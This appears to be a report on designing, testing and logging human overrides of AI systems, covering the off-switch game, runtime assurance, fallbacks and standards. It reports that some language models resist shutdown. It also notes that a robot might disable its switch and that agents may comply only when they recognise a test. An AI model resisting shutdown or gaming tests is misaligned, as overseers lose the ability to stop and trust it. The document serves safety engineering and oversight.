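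Real operators often fall short of such a threshold. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 60 per cent of an AI system's errors and wrongly overrode 4 per cent of its correct outputs. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, and a good action is again worth +10 and a bad one −10, acting alone is worth slightly more (9) than waiting for her review (8.92). But if a bad action is worth −100, acting alone is worth only 4.5 and waiting is worth 7.12. A system that accurately estimated how much harm it could do would therefore have a good reason to accept her supervision.

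Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average slope, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices depend more closely on what is actually good. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a power cut. A robot that treats the human's choices as random can't learn anything from them, so it gains nothing by waiting.

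An AI system is sometimes right not to defer to a human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. But a system that makes this judgement for itself may wrongly treat a competent operator as unfit to switch it off.

Making the robot less certain is only a partial remedy, because a robot that doubts everything is of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Further doubt gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Keeping a general-purpose agent correctable may therefore reduce its usefulness more than it would for a robot that only chooses between aisles.

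*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and any kind of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics. Both papers model a single decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, find out more and then decide. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human, which is hard to guarantee in a trained system. A standard would do better to require a stop mechanism that the system cannot interfere with than to rely on the system having the right incentives.

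### Whether AI models accept shutdown

Experiments since 2025, including some by Palisade Research, have found that many language models allow themselves to be shut down, but some do not reliably comply even when told to. Developers therefore have to test for compliance.

Such a test needs a definition of resistance. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for grading how a model responds, after additional training, to news of its own shutdown. The grader has to judge what the response tries to do about the shutdown and ignore its tone, so a polite request for a delay counts as resistance and a sentimental acceptance does not. This rule is sensible for grading words, but a model that agrees to a shutdown in conversation might behave differently when it controls a computer. For an agent, a tester also has to check that its processes have ended.

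Some developers want to train their models to accept being shut down. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids the models it builds itself from resisting correction or shutdown. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the duty concerns shutdown by authorised people, and that any agents to which a model delegates work must also obey shutdown instructions. That would cover the five helpers in the purchasing example, provided the instruction reaches them. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning, which should make it easier to notice when a model needs to be stopped.

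Under the draft, any violation of the code counts as a failure, a rule Reuters links to concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task. In the off-switch game, this changes the robot's payoff for acting without asking. If bypassing the human is worth −10 whatever the action achieves, waiting is always better, because the value of waiting, 7 − 10p, never falls below −3. This holds only if training gives the model that preference. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to use the revised code in developing models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

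Even a model that never resists shutdown can be slow to stop. If an agent checks for a stop command only between steps, and one step takes twenty minutes, it can keep working for up to twenty minutes after a manager presses stop.

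## What the system does after an override or when nobody responds

Stopping an AI system doesn't remove the need for the work it was doing. If the manager shuts down the purchasing agent on Monday, the warehouse will still need pallets on Thursday. A designer therefore has to choose a fallback, which is what the system does after an override, a fault or an unanswered request for human control. The warehouse robot's fallback can be to stand still, because it can usually do so for hours without endangering anyone. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and switching off a ventilator could kill the patient.

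### Stopping, carrying on and degraded operation

Engineers classify systems by how much of their function survives a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, propose definitions for cars that suit other machines too:

- A *fail-safe* system gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state.
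- A *fail-degraded* system stays safe and keeps its function, but performs below its normal level. An engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is an example.
- A *fail-operational* system stays safe and performs at least as well as it normally has to.

These terms describe faults, but they also fit overrides, because an override takes away what the AI was providing. If the manager shuts down the purchasing agent and a fixed rule reorders last month's quantities instead, the warehouse is in degraded operation.

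The right label depends on which fault occurs and which part of the system the label describes. Stolte and colleagues discuss an electronically steered car in which two motors move the steering rack. If one motor fails and goes limp, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required force, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely. If both motors fail, the car may have no steering at all. A manufacturer that calls its car fail-operational should therefore state which faults it means.

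Stolte and colleagues also found that published definitions of "fail-operational" conflict. Under some of them, a system qualifies even if it keeps only a core function until it reaches a safe state. A standard would need to define the term, or two products with the same label could behave very differently after an override.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

A fallback that keeps a machine moving needs its own controller. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks its result. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

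A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking instead whether the simple controller could still handle the situation that the command would produce. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

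Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. It belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance, which check a system's behaviour while it operates. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts and several ways to build them. On the warehouse robot, it could work like this:

1. The AI navigation software proposes a movement.
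2. A monitor predicts where the robot would be, and how fast it would be going, if it carried out that movement.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller, which can only brake, could still stop the robot before it hits anything.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, a switch disconnects the navigation software and the backup controller brakes.

The monitor doesn't need to know how the navigation software works, so the manufacturer can update that software without verifying the safety mechanism again. This separation suits AI that nobody can fully verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the safety layer for machines that use large general-purpose models. The main controller can also be a person, so after an override the same monitor could check the operator's joystick commands.

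Drone makers have a standard for this design. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269, 2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM, specifies a component that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more backups, which it calls "recovery functions". A human may serve as one of these backups.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the standard's 2021 edition, which some of them helped to write. Every situation in which the complex software operates must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that situation. For example, if braking on a ramp would tip the robot's load, the robot needs a gentler backup or has to stay off the ramp. By the same test, the remote operator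 doesn't count as a recovery function when the robot is moving at 3 metres per second, because she can't stop it in time.

Like the stop command, the backup has to keep working when the main software fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the monitor or the backup, the system loses that protection. Sha and his collaborators planned to put the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, where operating system faults can't affect it.

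Some fallbacks, such as landing a drone among buildings, are too complicated for a simple controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the backup proposes a manoeuvre and the monitor checks it. If the backup can't find a new safe manoeuvre, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

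### When to switch

A system can still be within its safety limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system within its limits, allowing for every delay before the backup takes effect.

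For the warehouse robot heading towards a stationary obstacle, this means switching as soon as

d ≤ v(τ + Δt) + v²/2a.

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, a is the braking rate, τ is the delay between a sensor reading and the brakes taking hold, and Δt is the time between two checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for Δt by adding a margin based on how fast the system can change between checks.

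Suppose the sensors take 0.1 seconds, the monitor and switch another 0.1, and the brakes 0.2, so that τ is 0.4 seconds. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared, the threshold is 2 × 0.5 + 4/4 = 2 metres. The remote operator needs 9.4 metres at the same speed, so she has a chance to act first, and the monitor stops the robot if she doesn't.

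The calculation assumes that the robot's speed stays constant until the brakes engage. If faulty navigation software could accelerate the robot at 1 metre per second squared during that half second, it would reach 2.5 metres per second and the threshold would have to be about 2.7 metres. A separate speed limiter would bring the threshold back to 2 metres.

The brakes must also work as well as the designer assumed. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, a robot with a 2-metre threshold could hit the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. The designer can set the threshold at 3 metres to allow for wet floors, but the robot will then brake earlier than necessary on dry ones. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this early braking by having the system choose among several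 backup controllers according to the conditions. Their design for mobile robots stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller was learned.

If a worker steps out 1 metre ahead of the robot, only a lower speed or an earlier view of the worker would help, whatever the threshold is.

### When the operator is silent or the link fails

In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a steep turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor radioed him three times to recover. By the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had begun to level the wings and pull up. The system responded to the approaching ground, so it didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

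A monitor that responds to the hazard works no matter why the operator hasn't responded, but it covers only hazards that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect. A system that depends on a person also needs a fallback for when that person can't be reached. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control or no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time. The regulation doesn't set that time, and choosing it involves a compromise.

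Suppose the operator's computer sends the robot a signal every 0.1 seconds and one in 100 is lost at random. A robot that stopped after one missing signal would stop about every ten seconds. If it waited for three missing signals in a row, it would stop about once every 28 hours, but it would travel 0.6 metres before starting to brake. Radio losses often come in bursts, so a real robot would probably stop more often than that.

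An automatic signal from the computer shows that the link works, but it can't show whether the operator is awake. To check that, the system needs a response only a person can give, such as holding down a button while driving or answering an alert. For machines that drive themselves, the regulation requires a supervisory function that alerts a person to danger, but it doesn't require that person to watch all the time. The machine must not operate if the function is inactive. The regulation sets no deadline for answering an alert, so a standard should set one and specify what the machine does if the person misses it.

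An aircraft that loses its link needs a different fallback. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. Sometimes ending the flight is safer for people on the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center design for low-altitude cargo aircraft in which the safety system terminates the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over people.

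### Holding the safe state and restarting

Some safe states last only as long as the fuel or battery. If a cargo drone has power for 30 minutes and the nearest landing site is 10 minutes away, it can circle for at most 20 minutes, or 15 if it keeps a 5-minute reserve. Then it has to head for the landing site, whether or not anyone has answered.

A standard would have to settle five things for each operating condition. The figures here are illustrative.

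| Operating condition | What triggers the fallback if nobody responds | Safe state and time allowed to reach it | Longest hold | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in an open aisle | Three missing signals, or an alert unanswered for 10 seconds | Standing still within 2 seconds | No fixed limit | The operator, once she can see the aisle |
| Robot in front of a fire exit | The same | Standing in the nearest free bay within 20 seconds, or still if the way is blocked | No fixed limit in a bay; 2 minutes at the exit, then staff move it | A worker on the spot |
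| Cargo drone over open country | No link for 5 seconds | Circling at a set height within 30 seconds | 15 minutes, then it lands | The remote pilot, after testing the link |
| Purchasing agent | A query unanswered for one hour | Fixed reorder rule within 1 minute | One week, then staff order by hand | The purchasing manager |

Once the danger has passed, the system can hand control back automatically or wait until a separate condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues call these designs *unlatched* and *latched*. An unlatched robot might brake for a pallet, slow enough for the monitor to return control, accelerate towards the pallet again and brake once more. A latched design could require the robot to be clear of the pallet, or a person to confirm, before the navigation software resumes.

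ASTM's 2017 edition distinguished temporary recoveries, after which the complex software resumes, from terminal ones, which last until the flight ends. It also treated repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex software was malfunctioning. A standard could base a restart rule on this, for example by requiring a robot that has stopped automatically three times in an hour to wait for a technician before restarting.

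The system can reasonably return to normal operation automatically if the monitor triggered the fallback and can tell that the hazard is gone. If a person overrode the system, the override should last until a person deliberately ends it.

### When the fallback itself causes harm

Any system that can take control of a machine can do so at the wrong moment. A backup controller that relied on a single sensor, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX, could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, although MCAS itself was not a fallback.

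The designers of Auto GCAS took this risk seriously enough to rank "do no harm" first among their requirements and "do not interfere" second. Preventing collisions came third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. In practice it led to several restrictions:

- **Excluded situations.** The system must not start a manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow.
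- **Checks on its own data.** It must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A wrong reading of the aircraft's attitude could otherwise make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground.
- **Late intervention.** In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that the system wouldn't be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.
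- **Human priority.** The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre, choose a lower level of protection or turn the system off.

Each restriction also removes some protection. If a pilot turns Auto GCAS off and then passes out, it can't save him. But pilots may switch off an intrusive system anyway. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots disable it.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening does little harm but failing to detect a person can cause an injury. A slow warehouse robot is more like the lift, so its monitor can be cautious. A drone that cuts its engines and descends by parachute whenever a sensor gives an odd reading would endanger people below.

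Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. A drone might have to climb to avoid a hillside but stay low to keep out of closed airspace. The designer can have it deal with the most critical danger first, even if it then enters the closed airspace, or have it look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the hillside and the airspace, which costs more to develop. Nagarajan and colleagues say the standard requires a clear order of priority but leaves the method to the designer.

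Hobbs and colleagues advise against using runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because it adds cost, components that can fail and openings for attackers.

### Undoing what has already happened

A fallback determines what happens next, but it doesn't undo what the AI has already done. If the purchasing agent ordered 1,000 pallets before the manager stopped it, the supplier will still deliver them unless somebody cancels the order. A standard needs separate requirements for reversal, because effects differ in how much time there is to reverse them and what information is needed to do it.

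| Effect | How long somebody can undo it | What the system must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| The robot put a crate on the wrong shelf | Until the crate leaves the building | The crate's identity and both locations |
| The agent changed a stock figure | Easily until somebody relies on the figure | The old value, the new value and all later changes |
| The agent ordered pallets | Until the supplier's cancellation deadline | The order number and the deadline |
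| The agent paid an invoice | Until the bank executes the payment; after that, usually only with the recipient's help | The payment reference and the recipient |
| The robot injured someone | Never | A record for treatment, investigation and compensation |

Restoring a backup of the whole database undoes correct changes along with the wrong ones. Suppose the agent corrupts 300 stock figures at 10 o'clock and the manager notices at noon. If she restores the backup from 9:59, she also erases two hours of correct entries by her staff. If the system had recorded the old value for each change and who made it, she could reverse only the agent's 300. She would still have to check any deliveries that staff had arranged using the wrong figures.

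An override can also interrupt a task halfway. The agent might record a transfer of 40 pallets by subtracting them from one warehouse's stock and then adding them to another's. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the records will be 40 pallets short. If the update is a transaction, like the robot's handover of control, either both steps take effect or neither does. This keeps the records consistent, but it can't undo physical actions, such as a lorry's departure.

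For actions that are hard to undo, the designer can build in a delay. If the agent holds every order above a certain value for two hours, the manager can cancel one during that time without involving the supplier. The hold has to last longer than people take to notice a mistake. If the manager reviews orders at five each afternoon, an order placed at nine in the morning with a two-hour hold will go to the supplier before she sees it.

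## Testing and recording overrides

The two-hour hold on the purchasing agent's orders would pass a test of its mechanism, because any order the manager cancels in time stays cancelled, but it offers no protection if she checks too late. A requirement for an override therefore rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The mechanism works when someone uses it.
- People use it in time.
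- The outcome is safer than it would be without the override.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. Validation also includes checking whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. For the warehouse robot, verification means timing its stop, and validation also means checking that the time limit protects people in a busy packing area.

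### Setting a pass mark

Suppose a standard requires a loaded robot moving at 2 metres per second to halt within two seconds of a stop command and stay still until someone releases it. A tester still has to know what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. ISO/IEC's controllability specification, TS 8200, defines success as "simultaneous achievement by all characteristics of required performance", so a robot that stops in 1.4 seconds but throws its load has failed. It also describes a stable state as one that stays constant, within a tolerance, for a specified period. A tester could therefore count the robot as still if it moves no more than 1 centimetre in ten minutes.

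A complete pass mark might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 stop commands to the robot fail, on wet and dry floors, with 95 per cent confidence. The European standards may not supply such a figure. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". That makes sense for a standard that applies across sectors, but it leaves providers to set the pass mark for their own overrides. A sector standard could set a minimum.

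The draft requires a written test plan in the provider's risk management file. If the plan is dated and includes the pass mark, an inspector can tell whether the provider chose the mark before seeing the results.

*AI Risk Management* counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as part of the probability of harm, so a provider can report a lower risk, before any testing, by assuming that the operator will use the override to stop the robot. The provider should have to support that assumption with evidence about the operator as well as the brakes.

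### Failure on demand

A safety function's *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it fails when it is needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels are based on the probability of failure on demand for functions needed no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often. ISO 13849-1, which covers machine control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e, based on the hourly rate.

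| Safety integrity level | Failures on demand, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if often needed | Performance levels in the same hourly range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | d |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | e |
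| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | None |

Performance level a is weaker than SIL 1. If workers stop the robot every week, the hourly column applies. At performance level d, the stop function would fail dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours, or 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from component failure data, duplicate parts and the share of faults the system detects by itself. Both standards also set requirements for the design process, because engineers can't predict design mistakes from component data.

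Overrides need regular testing because some faults stay hidden until someone needs the override. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ per year and technicians test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, as long as λT is small. Suppose the robot's stop receiver develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. The stop would fail on about 5 per cent of demands with yearly tests, and on about 0.1 per cent with weekly tests. If a standard specifies the hardware but not the test interval, the warehouse firm could choose yearly tests over weekly ones and make failure about fifty times as likely.

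These levels describe equipment. If the mechanism fails once in 1,000 attempts and the operator misses one hazard in 20, the override as a whole fails about 5.1 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of the operator.

### How many trials are enough

If a stop function fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A function that fails 1 time in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 trials in a row, and a less reliable one has a smaller chance. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

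At 30 seconds per trial, an automatic test rig needs 25 hours to run 3,000 trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure, or more than 100 days of continuous testing. A single failure raises the total needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 trials to about 4,750. The test plan should specify in advance how many trials are required after a failure, because a tester who continues until the figures look good will pass too many bad products.

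Recording how long each stop takes can reveal problems sooner than counting passed trials. If stops take 1.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two-second limit is four standard deviations above the mean. If the times are normally distributed, about 3 stops in 100,000 would exceed it. But this calculation doesn't account for failures such as a lost command or a frozen controller, so it can't replace the trials.

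A result of 3,000 trials without a failure holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose every trial took place on a dry floor, but 1 in 100 real emergencies happens on a wet floor, where the robot never stops in time. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, ten times the pass mark. Testing one robot 3,000 times also would not detect a badly fitted brake on another.

### Testing again after an update

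If an update changes the software that carries the stop command, earlier trials no longer count and the manufacturer has to start the trials over. If the stop runs on a separate circuit, earlier trials may still count, but only if the new navigation software doesn't make the robot drive faster or carry its load differently. With an automatic rig, a manufacturer could repeat the full 25-hour test for every release that affects stopping.

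The AI Act's "substantial modification" isn't a good trigger for retesting. In the definition CEN-CENELEC adopt, it covers only changes that the provider had not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. If a provider planned monthly navigation updates from the start, they might never count as substantial modifications. A standard for overrides should have its own triggers, such as any change to the command path, the robot's speed or the operator's screen. A new shift pattern should also be a trigger, because it can change how alert the operator is. DIN's contents pages for the draft oversight standard list a clause on reviewing oversight assignments, which would be a natural place for these triggers.

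### The tests in ISO/IEC TS 8200

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC's specification divides controllability checks into verification and validation. Verification has separate subclauses for functional and non-functional testing, and validation includes one on retrospective validation. Two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

Functional tests check what a system does. For the robot, a tester would trigger every transition in its state table, including a handover that nobody confirms, and then try to switch it directly from "stopped" to "automatic", which should be impossible. Non-functional tests check how well the system does it. The tester could measure the delay when 50 robots share the radio network, repeat the stop with a low battery, and try to steer the robot from an unauthorised computer.

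Since nobody can test every combination, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, an overview of testing methods, recommends prioritising tests according to the identified risks. For example, a tester with one day left should cut the radio link in the packing area before checking the colour of the status lamp.

Retrospective validation generally means judging a system by its record in use. The warehouse firm could review six months of operation to check whether each override stopped the system early enough and whether any near misses happened without an override. This can reveal hazards the designers never thought to test for, but it depends on good logs, and people are exposed to those hazards in the meantime.

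### Drills and evidence of benefit

Testers can't ask an operator to respond to 3,000 staged emergencies, and experiments on takeover and automation bias suggest that some people would miss some of them, so a realistic pass mark for people is lower. If 59 different operators all stop the robot in time, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such operators would fail. If 3 out of 100 fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.6 per cent. A firm with ten operators can't reach 59 by testing each one six times, because repeated results from the same person aren't independent.

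Watching overseers at work, as Langer and colleagues propose, would supply such evidence before a product goes on sale. Unannounced drills in the warehouse can supply more once the product is in use. A supervisor puts a dummy in the aisle at an ordinary moment, perhaps five hours into a shift, and records when the dummy became visible, when the operator pressed stop and when the robot came to rest. If the operator knows a drill is coming, the result mostly shows what she can do when she expects trouble. Drills can also reveal hidden faults in the receiver and brakes. They need some care, since a sudden stop can throw a load, and operators who see frequent dummies may hesitate over a real person.

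It is harder to show that the override makes the warehouse safer. Suppose robots without an override injure someone once in 100,000 trips, and the override halves that rate. A conventional trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 4.7 million trips with the override and as many without it, and no responsible firm would run the trips without it. The practical substitute is to stage hazards with dummies, compare how many the robot hits with and without an operator, and count the unnecessary stops.

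### What a log has to hold

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to spell out that duty. It relies on the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which gives "user override event" as an example of an event to log. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither document was final in June 2026.

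The list of log fields below is what an investigator would need after an override, with made-up values for the robot.

| Field | Example | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| State before | Automatic, 2 metres per second, full load, software version 4.2 | What the operator was dealing with |
| Who acted | Operator 12, at the remote desk | Authority and training |
| When | Dummy visible at 14:03:05.0, stop pressed at 14:03:08.7 | Whether the response fitted the time budget |
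| Command | Stop, by radio | Which control point and command path she used |
| Result | Robot received the command and braked, load stayed on | Whether the mechanism worked |
| Time to a safe state | Standing still at 14:03:10.2, after 1.5 seconds | Whether the stop met the two-second limit |

The robot can't log when a person became visible if its software never recognised them, so an investigator has to find that moment in the stored camera images. The software version matters because the European draft defines traceability, for the purposes of the AI Act, as being able to reconstruct how the system was working. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market.

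Timestamps need a common clock. If the clock on the operator's screen runs 0.6 seconds ahead of the robot's, a 2.3-second stop will appear to take 1.7 seconds and pass. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to justify the accuracy and precision of timestamps, and to specify what happens when, for example, the log's memory is full. It also allows the logging component to sit outside the AI system, which helps because a robot with frozen software can't record its own failure to stop.

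Logs should also record when an expected override doesn't happen. CEN-CENELEC's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so an unanswered alert can count as one. The draft's clauses on events to log are organised by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, and their titles don't mention overrides. A standard for overrides should therefore require logs to include both overrides and unanswered alerts. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps among the details that the international draft calls for in error logs. These would show what the robot did after the alert went unanswered.

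How long to keep the log depends on the harm. Where harm is irreversible, prEN 18229-1 requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. That may take a day for a crushed foot but could take years for a missed tumour. Names in old logs raise privacy concerns, which a firm can reduce by storing operator numbers in the log and keeping the list of names separately.

### Why a low override rate proves little

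If operators override the robots 20 times in 10,000 trips, there could have been 20 dangerous situations, all of them caught, or 200, of which the operators caught only one in ten. A fall from 40 overrides to 20 could mean that the software has improved or that the operators have stopped looking.

Drills help to tell these apart. If operators catch 18 of 20 staged hazards, the 20 real overrides correspond to about 22 dangerous situations. If they catch 2 of 20, the estimate is 200. The estimate of 200 is rough because catching 2 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 1 and 32 per cent, which would put the number of dangerous situations between roughly 60 and 1,600. Staged hazards may also be easier to spot than real ones. Some of the overrides may have been unnecessary, so a reviewer has to check them before counting them as dangerous situations.

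Using the override rate as a target makes it even less informative. If a manager gives bonuses to shifts with few stops, operators will wait longer before pressing the button, and the rate will fall while the aisle becomes more dangerous. A firm should report overrides alongside unanswered alerts, near misses and drill results.

### Whether the figures apply to learned systems

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out, such as relays, which fail more or less at random. But a neural network gives wrong answers on particular kinds of input, and its developers often don't know which, so a figure such as 1 in 1,000 may be meaningless for AI.

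The objection is strong against figures calculated from component data. These calculations often assume that duplicate parts fail independently, but two copies of the same neural network make the same mistake when given the same picture, so the second copy adds no protection.

The argument is weaker against figures from trials, because the 3/n rule doesn't depend on why something fails. The rule does require that the trials be independent, that they resemble real demands and that the system stay the same. These conditions are hard to meet with learned software. A person detector might pass 3,000 trials with people standing up and still miss someone crouching to tie a shoe. A system that keeps learning in use changes constantly. If a firm updates its system weekly and manages only 40 trials between updates, all without a failure, it can't rule out a failure rate of 7 per cent.

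Keeping learned software out of the command path avoids the problem, because the ordinary reliability figures still apply to the stop circuit. That isn't always possible. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* describes NASA experiments in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter. Its adaptive software was meant to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The software interpreted what the pilot intended, so the pilot's commands passed through it.

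Some AI agents may also be able to recognise a test. If an agent accepts shutdown 3,000 times when it can tell it is being tested, those trials aren't a fair sample of what it will do in ordinary use. Testers would have to make the trials indistinguishable from ordinary use, or cut off the agent's access from outside, which doesn't require its cooperation.

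## Medical devices and clinical software

What an override must do depends mainly on whether the software advises a clinician or treats the patient directly. A doctor who disagrees with advice can disregard it or record something else, and nothing happens to the patient until the doctor decides. If a device is already delivering a drug or air, overriding it means taking over the treatment.

### Software that advises a clinician

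The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that took its current form on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exclusion:

- The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
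- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A tool that looks for haemorrhages on head scans fails the first condition, however easily a radiologist can disregard it.

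The fourth condition comes closest to requiring an override. To meet it, the FDA recommends stating the software's intended patients and users, the data it needs and the required data quality. Clinicians should also get a plain-language description of how the algorithm was developed, what data the developers used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should identify any of the individual patient's data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. In one FDA example, software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, shows how the patient's details match guideline criteria, and indicates whether an expected item was missing from the record. A doctor who sees that a potassium result is missing has a specific reason to doubt the list.

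All this takes time to read, so FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition. It argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, but it cites only one conference paper from 2004, which is thin support for a general claim. The conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because even a doctor free of automation bias can't study a validation summary in two minutes.

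Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA's examples help a little. The table pairs similar programs that each give a single recommendation or estimate. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for the programs in the left column if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

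| No enforcement intended | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

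The developer of a tool that predicts heart attacks in the coming week would have to guess which column it belongs in.

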